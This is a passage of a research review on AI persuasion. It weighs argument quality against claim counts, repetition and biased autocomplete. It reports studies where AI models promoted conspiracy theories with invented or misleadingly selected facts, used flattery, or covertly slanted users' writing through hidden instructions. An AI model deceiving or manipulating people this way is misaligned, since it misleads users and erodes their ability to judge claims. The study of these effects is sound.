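O'Keefe's objection defeats the claim that people respond to good arguments. It weakens the claim that some attitude change depends on thinking less, because a pretest doesn't guarantee that the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments will shrink when the issue is remote from people's lives. Change that appears only when people scrutinise a message is argument-driven even if the arguments they accept are bad. But AI makes the pretest riskier, because pilot readers might have favourable thoughts about a fluent,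 expert-sounding reply, and researchers would then label it strong because of its style.

An independent standard would judge arguments on accuracy, relevance and logical support, regardless of whether people like them. Suppose the AI says that traffic fell by 20% after another city introduced a charge. Researchers could check whether traffic fell by that much, whether that bears on the charge under discussion, and whether the charge caused the fall. An accurate and relevant figure could still support the conclusion poorly if the city opened a metro line in the same year.

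In the 2002 paper, two judges applied a standard of this kind to the exam arguments, using a fixed list of questions for each type of argument. For an argument that explains a result by a cause, for instance, they asked whether other explanations were plausible. For the strong arguments, 90% of the answers were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. As O'Keefe had expected, Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments were therefore better by a standard that did not depend on readers' reactions.

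If better arguments persuade more, that does not show that readers were responding to what made them better. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz separated argument strength (how likely the promised consequence is) from argument valence (how desirable it is). Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak exam arguments only in valence. The two judges found differences in both, so ordinary readers may have missed the faults in the reasoning. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied strength, valence and personal involvement separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and found that texts promising more desirable consequences were more persuasive.

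A participant in the charge study could likewise think hard about how pleasant quieter streets would be and never ask whether the charge would make them quieter. Her attitude change would be argument-driven, but an AI could still persuade her by promising attractive things without good grounds.

The 2002 paper's experimental texts also show how to vary logical support alone. Both versions promise the same benefit of an exam, higher grades, but the weak version adds a sentence revealing that the university replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The weak version therefore contains one more fact than the strong one, so if participants found it less convincing, they could not have been counting facts.

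### Experts against AI

The large studies of AI persuasion have used accuracy as their independent standard, probably because software can check a claim against the web more easily than it can judge whether the claim supports a conclusion. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI changed attitudes more than elite debaters did. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

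In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, chatted by text with a human or an AI for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to focus on information. The control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

The researchers tried to make the human competitors as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about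 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 debaters who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching raised their effect by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The 4.1 is the AI's lead within the second experiment. Its lead over the uncoached debaters, calculated the same way, was 6.0. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

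In the fourth experiment, a fundraising contest for Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. The researchers based their account of claims on the attitude experiments.

### Slowing the AI down

On average, elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI whose reply length and speed were limited to match the debaters'. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to keep the overall average close to the debaters'. The limited AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

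The unrestricted AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters, but the slowed AI's lead over them was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

If the number of claims explains the AI's advantage, then slowing it down should mainly reduce participants' sense of having been informed. Their ratings broadly fit this. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while participants rated the AI 7.5 points more human. The smaller falls might mean that a slow, terse partner is less pleasant, or that less persuaded people rated everything lower.

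Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed or unrestricted AI, so the limits caused the 4.2-point difference. But the limits changed the length of the replies, their speed and the number of claims together. Hackenburg and colleagues raise another possibility, that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of objections. If so, the AI's extra claims would work because people do not weigh them. Researchers could vary length and speed separately, with a long reply after 92 seconds and a short one immediately, to see which matters.

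To test whether claims account for the AI's lead, the researchers also regressed final attitudes on the logarithm of the number of claims and on whether the persuader was human. With claims in the equation and the slowed AI excluded, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (−3.0 to 1.1), so the number of claims accounted statistically for most of the gap. This is in effect a mediation analysis, and it has the usual weakness that the mediator, the number of claims a persuader made, was not randomised. The interval also allows up to 3 points of the AI's lead to come from something else.

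When the researchers included the slowed AI, the sign reversed, and humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that made as many claims (−0.1 to 3.0). This happened because the coached debaters did at least as well as the slowed AI with fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6, while the slowed AI made 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 lowered its effect by 4.2 points, then the debaters should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the slowed AI. They may have chosen better claims or built more on what the listener said, or the long waits may have hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to its claims.

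Other checks support the claim-density account. Persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, so a more confident style does not explain its lead. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

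### More claims, true or not

Across 13 conditions, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90). The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75). If people were persuaded by accurate information, counting only the accurate claims should have improved the prediction.

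The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only 13 data points, and the two counts rise and fall together because accurate claims are a large part of all claims. The software that checked accuracy also makes mistakes, which add noise to the accurate count but not to the total. That noise alone could make the accurate count a worse predictor, even if truth mattered somewhat.

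But listeners in these experiments could barely tell which persuaders had made things up (r = 0.05), so they probably could not give false claims less weight. This counts against the idea that listeners respond specifically to accurate arguments, though they may still respond to arguments in general.

Claim counts also depend on who counts and how. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the median conversation contained 7 claims, and 52 of the 1,500 conversations contained none. Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI averaged 37. Counts can be compared within a study that uses one method, as with the fall from 37 to 12, but there is no reason to expect 12 claims in one study to equal 12 in another.

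### Three explanations and an experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between their three explanations of why more claims persuade more.

Each claim may change a participant's attitude a little. Someone who learns that a congestion charge cut traffic may support it slightly more, and slightly more again after learning that it also paid for buses.

Making more claims may also raise the chance of including one that persuades the listener. If each claim independently has a probability p of being an argument a given listener would accept, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, 12 claims would persuade 46% of listeners and 37 claims would persuade 85%. A listener persuaded by one of the 37 claims may be unaffected by the other 36.

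People may take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that if strong messages are usually longer, people may learn that "length implies strength". They cite as support a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message with nine arguments than with one that had three.

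The first two explanations describe argument-driven change, and the third describes exposure-driven change. To separate them, researchers could give participants four versions of the charge chat. One would use four good claims, picked at random from a pool of twelve. Another would use all twelve. Another would use four good claims and eight feeble ones, and the last would use only the four that bear on what the participant had said, in an earlier survey, mattered most to her. The effects might be:

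| If persuasion works because... | Four random | All twelve | Four good, eight feeble | Four chosen to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each claim adds weight | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| one claim fits the listener | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| the number looks impressive | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

All three explanations predict the same difference between four claims and twelve, so counting claims in ordinary conversations can't settle the question. Their predictions differ for the two versions that existing studies lack. Real results would probably fit a mixture of the explanations, and weak claims might make people less persuaded if they noticed them. Researchers would have to identify the weak claims by an independent standard, since a pretest would bring back O'Keefe's problem. They could also tell some participants that the charge concerns a distant city. If people treat the number of claims as a cue, the eight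 weak claims should help most with those participants, who have the least reason to read closely.

### Towards the truth and away from it

In the truth-asymmetry test, researchers randomly assign an AI to argue for a true or a false conclusion and compare how far it moves people in each case, so they don't have to judge individual arguments. True conclusions usually have better evidence behind them, so if people change their minds by weighing reasons, an AI should move them further towards true claims than false ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this, which is that a deceptive persuader can tailor its arguments to what listeners find convincing without being constrained by the facts. It also suggests a version for questions whose true answer is uncertain. If an AI can move people equally well to either side of such a question,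 its persuasive power can't depend much on which side is right.

Costello and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, in which an AI promoted or debunked conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The participants were undecided about the theories, which matters because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The researchers included no unrelated-chat control, relying on earlier studies in which such chats barely changed belief. The table shows the change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale, and how many of the AI's claims were false when it promoted a theory.

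| AI | Promoting the theory | Debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, where the AI was free to lie, its effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. With safeguards removed, the AI moved people 1.5 points further towards the theories than away from them (−1.0 to 4.0), so the truth is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about a point in that experiment. Some of the newer models were better at moving people towards the theories, and others were better at moving them away.

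This null result does not show that the change was exposure-driven, because the AI could invent evidence, so the false side's arguments no longer looked worse. The test has much power to detect reasoning only when the AI has to use true material, and in that condition the truth did have an advantage. Part of this advantage arose because the accurate AI declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Among conversations matched to remove this difference, debunking still led by 3.1 points, though the interval (0.1 to 6.1) only just excludes zero and the analysis was exploratory.

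An AI can also mislead with true statements. Costello and colleagues examined conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, and in the quarter with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The AI chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which is called paltering. Judging arguments by the accuracy of their claims would miss this, but judging them by whether the claims support the conclusion would catch it. Lying more also did not go with persuading more in the last three rows of the table, where Claude told the fewest lies and moved people furthest towards the theories.

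The truth did produce large individual changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group, and the pattern was similar with the newer models. A single decisive fact might cause such a large change in someone who had never heard it. Large drops may also have been easier than large rises because participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise.

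Debunking had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to post. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers think people take more care when a false post could damage their reputation. If so, the advantage comes from caution about public statements rather than from how people weigh evidence in private.

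Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments don't show whether people respond to good arguments or to many claims, because the ratings differ between analyses. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the ratings were higher for the debunking AI.

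Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a version of the test on questions with a right answer. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. In the last discussion, the AI always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true. The difference was not significant, but with only one such discussion per student, the study could have missed an advantage for true answers of about 5 points on the confidence scale.

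The questions were hard, and an earlier group of students had answered only 47% of them correctly, no better than guessing. People who know so little about a question have few reasons to set against a fluent explanation. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only when participants had been very confident in their first answer, and none when the AI merely stated an answer without discussing it. That is roughly what one would expect if people weigh reasons when they know enough to do so. But confidence was not randomly assigned, and confident people may differ in other ways. In the same experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting.

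## Repetition, familiarity and biased writing suggestions

People who know too little about a subject to judge a claim can still notice whether they have seen it before. If an AI arguing for the city-centre charge repeatedly tells a participant that the charge would clean the air, the claim may come to seem truer or more appealing to her just because she keeps seeing it.

### Liking and believing what is familiar

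In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they become familiar. Lynn Hasher and two co-authors first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), Hasher's team had college students rate statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher validity ratings, whether they were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") or false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials").

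The usual explanation for both effects is processing fluency, the ease of taking something in. People read a sentence more easily when they have read it before, and they take that ease as a sign that the sentence is true. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), they do this because fluency and truth have often gone together in their experience. People also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. In a related theory, the ease comes from memory, because each repetition strengthens the link between the ideas in a statement. On this theory, a participant who has heard "charge" and "cleaner air" together several times would find the next sentence that joins them a little more natural.

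Knowing the facts does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition made "The fastest land animal is the leopard" seem truer to people who knew it was the cheetah, and others in which it made even the claim that the earth is a perfect square seem truer.

### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small-study effects, repeated statements scored about a third of a standard deviation higher for truth than new ones (g = 0.37, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). Small-study effects arise when small studies report larger effects than big ones, often because small studies with null results go unpublished. The correction fits a line relating each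 effect to the variance of its estimate and takes the effect where that variance would be zero. This lowers the estimate by about a third, from the uncorrected 0.57 reported in the paper's *Supplementary Information*.

Some of the data behind these figures were missing and had to be filled in. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* but abandoned it because too many articles left out the figures needed to calculate an effect size. The previous meta-analysis, from 2010, filled in missing standard deviations for 23 of its 51 studies. Ye and colleagues also filled in missing data, and their uncorrected estimate ranges from 0.46 to 0.65 depending on the values they used. That whole range is well above zero, so the missing data cast doubt on the size of the effect but not on its existence.

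The *Truth Effect Database* collects studies that shared every individual response. *An overview of TED* puts the effect at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 points out of 100. It also reports a standardised effect of 0.70, almost twice the corrected figure in the meta-analysis. Some of the difference arises because the database includes only studies with open data and its estimate isn't corrected for small-study effects. Another reason is that participants rated about 63 statements each, and averaging over so many ratings removes most of the noise, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates the standardised effect. Participants in a chat study usually rate their support for a policy on only one or a few questions, so a g of 0.37 from this literature and a d of 0.37 from a chat study are not the same amount of change.

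The illusory truth effect also varies a good deal between people. Its standard deviation between participants in the database is 0.10, which is larger than the average effect. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about one person in five shows no effect or a reversed one.

Repetition can raise belief in a claim by more than it changes attitude. Suppose it makes participants 8 points surer that the charge would clean the air, and each point adds 0.2 points to their support for the charge. The repetition would then account for 1.6 of the 6 points in the invented study, provided nothing else about the chat changed.

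### What strengthens and weakens it

Ye and colleagues found that four features of the experiments accounted for some of the large variation between results: the type of statement, the instructions at first exposure, how long the statement stayed on screen, and whether participants received any sign that it was true or false. In the supplement, the corrected effect without any such sign is 0.43.

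| What told participants about the statements | When it marked them as true | When it marked them as false |
|---|---|---|
| A source that is always right, or always wrong | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Feedback straight after each judgement | 0.67 | −0.58 |
| Feedback later on | 0.75 | −0.90 |
| A qualifier such as "it is certain that" or "it is unlikely that" | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| A "true" or "false" label | −0.60 (one effect) | 0.27 |

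A negative value means that participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, presumably because they remembered the correction. Several cells rest on fewer than ten effect sizes, and Ye and colleagues caution against relying on them. What people know about the source seems to matter about as much as repetition. Participants who knew that a source was always wrong did not reliably rate its repeated statements as truer. "False" labels did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition, though with only five effect sizes the analysis may have missed a reduction. Repetition and trust therefore overlap in a chat study. An AI's thirtieth mention of cleaner air probably has more effect on a participant who believes the AI than on one who does not, so removing the repetition also removes some of the effect of trust.

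The number of repetitions matters less and less as it grows. Hassan and Barber showed people obscure but true trivia up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and had them rate the truth of old and new statements a week later. In the first experiment, with 51 participants, repeated statements averaged 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 6 and new ones 3.76. Perceived truth rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so that a second encounter raised it most and every later one added less. If n is the number of earlier mentions, the pattern is roughly

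perceived truth = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

where a is the rating of a new statement and b is the gain from a single earlier mention. Under this rule, one mention gives a gain of b, three give 2b, seven give 3b, fifteen give 4b and thirty-one give 5b. An AI that mentions cleaner air thirty-one times would gain five times as much from it as an AI that mentions it once, though most of the mentions would add very little each.

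The rule complicates experiments on chats, because a participant whose AI said once that the charge would clean the air meets the claim a second time when the final questionnaire asks about it. Even a chat with a single mention therefore includes the largest step of the repetition effect, so only a claim the AI never made can serve as the baseline. In the crossed design with one or thirty mentions, some of the 1 point that all four versions shared could come from that step.

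Repetition can also backfire when people notice it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback repeated one sentence about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the sentence seem truer, but readers also recognised an attempt to persuade them and resisted it, which masked the increase in perceived truth. A chat in which an AI keeps returning to one claim is more like that interview than a list of trivia, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect of repetition in conversation.

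Whether people judge a statement's truth when they first read it matters more than any of this. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed participants 60 statements about invented products, such as a supplement from a brand called Blofensir, then asked them to rate the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. Participants who had only read the statements at first rated the repeated ones as truer than the new ones, while those who had judged each statement's truth at first rated both sets as equally true. Earlier experiments, which Bell and colleagues cite, found the same when true and false statements were equally common.

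A reviewer of the meta-analysis suggested in the *Peer Review File* that this is because asking whether a claim is true implies that it might not be. The reviewer also cited an experiment in which a warning reduced the effect when it came before the first exposure but not when it came just before the final ratings.

Researchers could use this in the charge study by telling half the participants to judge, after every reply, whether the AI's claims are accurate. If the 6-point change fell to 5, repetition might account for the lost point. But people who check claims for accuracy also look harder at the arguments, so a weak case would persuade them less for that reason too. A fall would therefore show that some of the change depended on participants not checking the claims, but not whether repetition or weak arguments produced it. A manipulation check that asks during the chat whether a claim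 seems true may eliminate the repetition effect in the same way.

### Rating truth, liking, interest and importance

Most studies of the illusory truth effect ask participants to rate only truth. If repetition also made statements seem more interesting, important and pleasant, these studies would mistake mere exposure for illusory truth. Researchers can distinguish the two by having people rate repeated and new statements on all four qualities. Higher ratings for repeated statements on truth alone indicate illusory truth, while higher ratings on all four indicate mere exposure.

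Bouleimen and colleagues ran this test on four language models to learn whether the models share human biases, because researchers use such models as stand-ins for people in simulations of social media. The results show how the method works, but since the test included no people, they don't show whether chatbot users are prone to either effect.

Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and fifteen others appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen on a scale from 1 to 7. Separate runs measured truth, importance, interest and sentiment, which is the closest of the four to liking. With 100 statements, ten versions of the feeds and three repeats of each, this produced 336,000 ratings.

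To describe the results, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and each quality:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

Here r is a statement's average rating when the model had not seen it, r′ is its average rating after repetition, and 4 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the gain for a statement that would otherwise score 4, and the tilt measures how the gain varies with r. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, the offset for truth was 0.87 and the tilt was −0.37. Repetition therefore raised a statement rated 4 to about 4.9, a doubtful one rated 2 to about 3.6, and a credible one rated 6 only to about 6.1.

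This regression can't show whether truth rose by more than the other qualities did, so Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted a single model to all the ratings. It gave these average changes, on the seven-point scale:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Truth minus the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | +0.51 |
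| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 | +0.07 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a different pattern in each of four models' ratings of repeated statements. They interpret Gemma's as illusory truth, because its truth ratings rose more than any others, and Qwen's as mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition made no reliable difference to GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but the model rated repeated statements as less interesting.

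The labels are less certain than the numbers. Gemma's ratings rose on all four qualities, so by the simple rule it shows mere exposure with some illusory truth. The last column, which is not part of the published analysis, subtracts the average change on the other three scales from the change on truth. By that measure Qwen and Llama are almost the same, though one is labelled mere exposure and the other a small case of illusory truth. Comparing gains across scales also assumes that a one-point gain in truth is equivalent to a one-point gain in interest. Differences between feeds, meaning the posts around a statement, accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, model and type of rating together accounted for 6.4%.

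In an earlier test by Griffin and colleagues (2023), on an OpenAI model since withdrawn, repetition raised truth ratings and left the other three ratings unchanged. The pattern changed from one model to the next, which is a reason not to use such models to predict how people will respond to repetition.

### The same test in a chat

In a chat about the charge, researchers could write sixteen claims, for instance that it would clean the air or pay for new buses. For each participant, a computer would pick four at random that the AI never makes, four that it makes once without support, four that it makes once with evidence, and four that it makes five times without support. Afterwards, participants would rate all sixteen from 0 to 100. The averages might be:

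| How the AI treated the claim | Truth | Importance | Interest | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never made it | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Made it once, without support | 53 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Made it once, with evidence | 61 | 54 | 52 | 52 |
| Made it five times, without support | 58 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In this example, repetition alone makes a claim seem 8 points truer and changes nothing else, which is the pattern of illusory truth. The 3 and the 8 follow the logarithmic rule, with b = 3 points. If every value in the bottom row were 58, the pattern would be mere exposure. Evidence adds 8 points to a claim the AI makes once, and that gain depends on the reasons.

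Every participant receives all four treatments, so a trait such as openness can't create a difference between them, and a general liking for the AI raises all sixteen ratings together. The chat experiments by Hackenburg, Costello, Argyle and their colleagues lack this comparison because they varied the AI's instructions, evidence and format, but not how often it repeated a particular claim.

The truth rating alone cannot separate illusory truth from persuasion by argument, because good evidence raises it too, so the design needs unsupported claims. The importance rating is also harder to interpret in a chat than in a list of trivia. If the AI keeps mentioning the buses, a participant may reasonably conclude that buses are central to the scheme and rate the claim as more important, even if familiarity has no effect. Interest and liking ratings are better evidence of mere exposure here, since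 emphasis gives no obvious reason to find a claim pleasant.

The AI would also be hard to control. Most laboratory studies repeat statements word for word, but an AI rarely does, and the effect of propaganda whose wording changes is a separate question. As in any chat without evidence, the AI may lose participants' trust if it dodges their questions. Researchers could choose claims that people seldom challenge, or script the AI's statements and let it improvise only between them.

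Finally, participants rate single claims, whereas this report is about attitudes to the charge. Because each participant receives every treatment, the experiment can't show which one changed her overall support. To find that out, researchers would have to randomise whole chats of equal length, so that one group hears a few claims repeatedly without evidence and another hears the same claims once with evidence.

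### When familiarity is a fair guide

Relying on familiarity can be sensible. Suppose a resident has come across 60% of the true claims about traffic in her city and 30% of the false ones. Having met a claim before then doubles the odds that it is true, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. If her friends and newspapers are mostly accurate, she loses little by trusting what sounds familiar.

The calculation works only if true claims reach her more often than false ones. An AI instructed to argue for the charge will mention cleaner air thirty times whether or not the charge cleans the air, so the later mentions carry no information. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* makes the more general point that fluency is correlated with truth, coherence and what other people believe, but people are bad at noticing where a particular feeling of ease came from.

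Whether people correct for an unreliable source depends on how plainly someone tells them it is unreliable. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned that every statement they had read was false, and then treated ease of processing as a sign of falsity. But in their own experiments, it made no difference whether 20% or 60% of the statements carried an advertising label. In earlier work, people in the same situation had used the share of advertising to guess where a statement came from, so the participants seem to have known that most of the material was advertising without using that knowledge to judge its truth. A chatbot user who is vaguely aware that an AI may be biased is probably closer to these participants than to people who know that everything they read was false.

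An attitude change caused by repetition is exposure-driven, whether or not it is reasonable, unless the person weighs the repetition as evidence, for example by reasoning that three newspapers with different owners have reported the same fall in traffic.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

An AI can also expose people to an opinion without addressing them, as when an autocomplete tool suggests words that may lean one way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a participant paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation,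 which they could accept word by word or ignore.

Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their writing that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also changed participants' answers to a later survey. Among unaided writers, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

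The unaided group is not an active control, because its members had no assistant. But the two assistants differed only in which side they took and pushed opinion in opposite directions, so the content of the suggestions must have mattered. The design is weaker on prior opinions. The researchers did not measure these before the task because they feared participants would feel bound by them. They asked about them afterwards instead, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

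Few participants simply let the assistant write for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. People who finished quickly favoured the assistant's side more in their posts, which fits with some accepting suggestions to save time, but those who spent four to six minutes also shifted. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

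Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains all of this. They reason that if the assistant had convinced people with arguments, opinions should have drifted over the course of the post, but the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, since one good suggestion can persuade someone during the first sentence, and a post may lean because its author accepted the suggested words without changing their mind. People who fail to notice a slant may also still have weighed the reasons. Someone can find an argument about lonely teenagers convincing without realising that the assistant never offers one on the other side.

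Repetition may have contributed to the attitude change. The researchers set the model to avoid repeating its wording, but a participant who paused ten times would have seen the same conclusion ten times in different words. They varied which side the assistant took but not how many suggestions it made, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition.

### Writing as self-persuasion

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended the work in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift towards the assistant's side of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points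 on a scale from 0 to 100. As in the earlier experiment, most people saw nothing wrong with the suggestions, and about three quarters found them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

The researchers also had some participants read similar arguments as a ready-made list, which changed attitudes less than the suggestions did. Both groups saw arguments for the same side, so the difference must come from how they encountered them. People can skim a list, but a suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence, and they have to read it to decide whether to use it. A suggestion also continues the point they are making, so it may answer their concerns better than a general list. Either would make the same reasons count for more, so the extra change could be driven by argument rather than exposure.

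Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the assistant's bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. This counts against the idea that the suggestions work only because people think the assistant is neutral. It is little evidence about the other causes, because a good reason is still good after a warning, and someone who wrote a sentence in favour of the death penalty has still written it after learning that the assistant was biased.

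The researchers' explanation starts from the fact that participants write the slanted view themselves. Psychologists have long known that expressing a view can change what a person believes. Jakesch and colleagues had already suggested self-perception theory as an explanation. It holds that people without firm opinions infer what they think from what they do. On this account, a participant who writes that social media brings people together concludes that she believes it.

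According to PsyPost, about 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Self-persuasion in the narrow sense can't explain their shift, because they had not written the assistant's sentences. They may have put its ideas into their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. This group was also self-selected, and it has no exact counterpart among the unaided participants because nobody knows which of them would have refused every suggestion.

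A similar problem affects the opposite finding, by Jakesch and colleagues, that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. Acceptance is an unrandomised mediator, and people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more suggestions. Prior agreement therefore confounds acceptance, just as openness confounded perceived argument strength in the charge study.

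When Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues had people debate a chatbot, those who argued against their own view shifted less than those who defended it, which also seems to contradict self-persuasion. But under self-perception theory, it matters that the researchers assigned the sides, because participants could attribute their words to the assignment. People using a writing assistant believe they chose every sentence, so they can't explain their words that way.

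Self-persuasion does not fit neatly into either argument-driven or exposure-driven change. If writing a post makes a person think of reasons and weigh them, the change is argument-driven, even though the assistant steered her toward a position. If she only infers her opinion from the fact that she wrote the post, the quality of the reasons does not affect the change.

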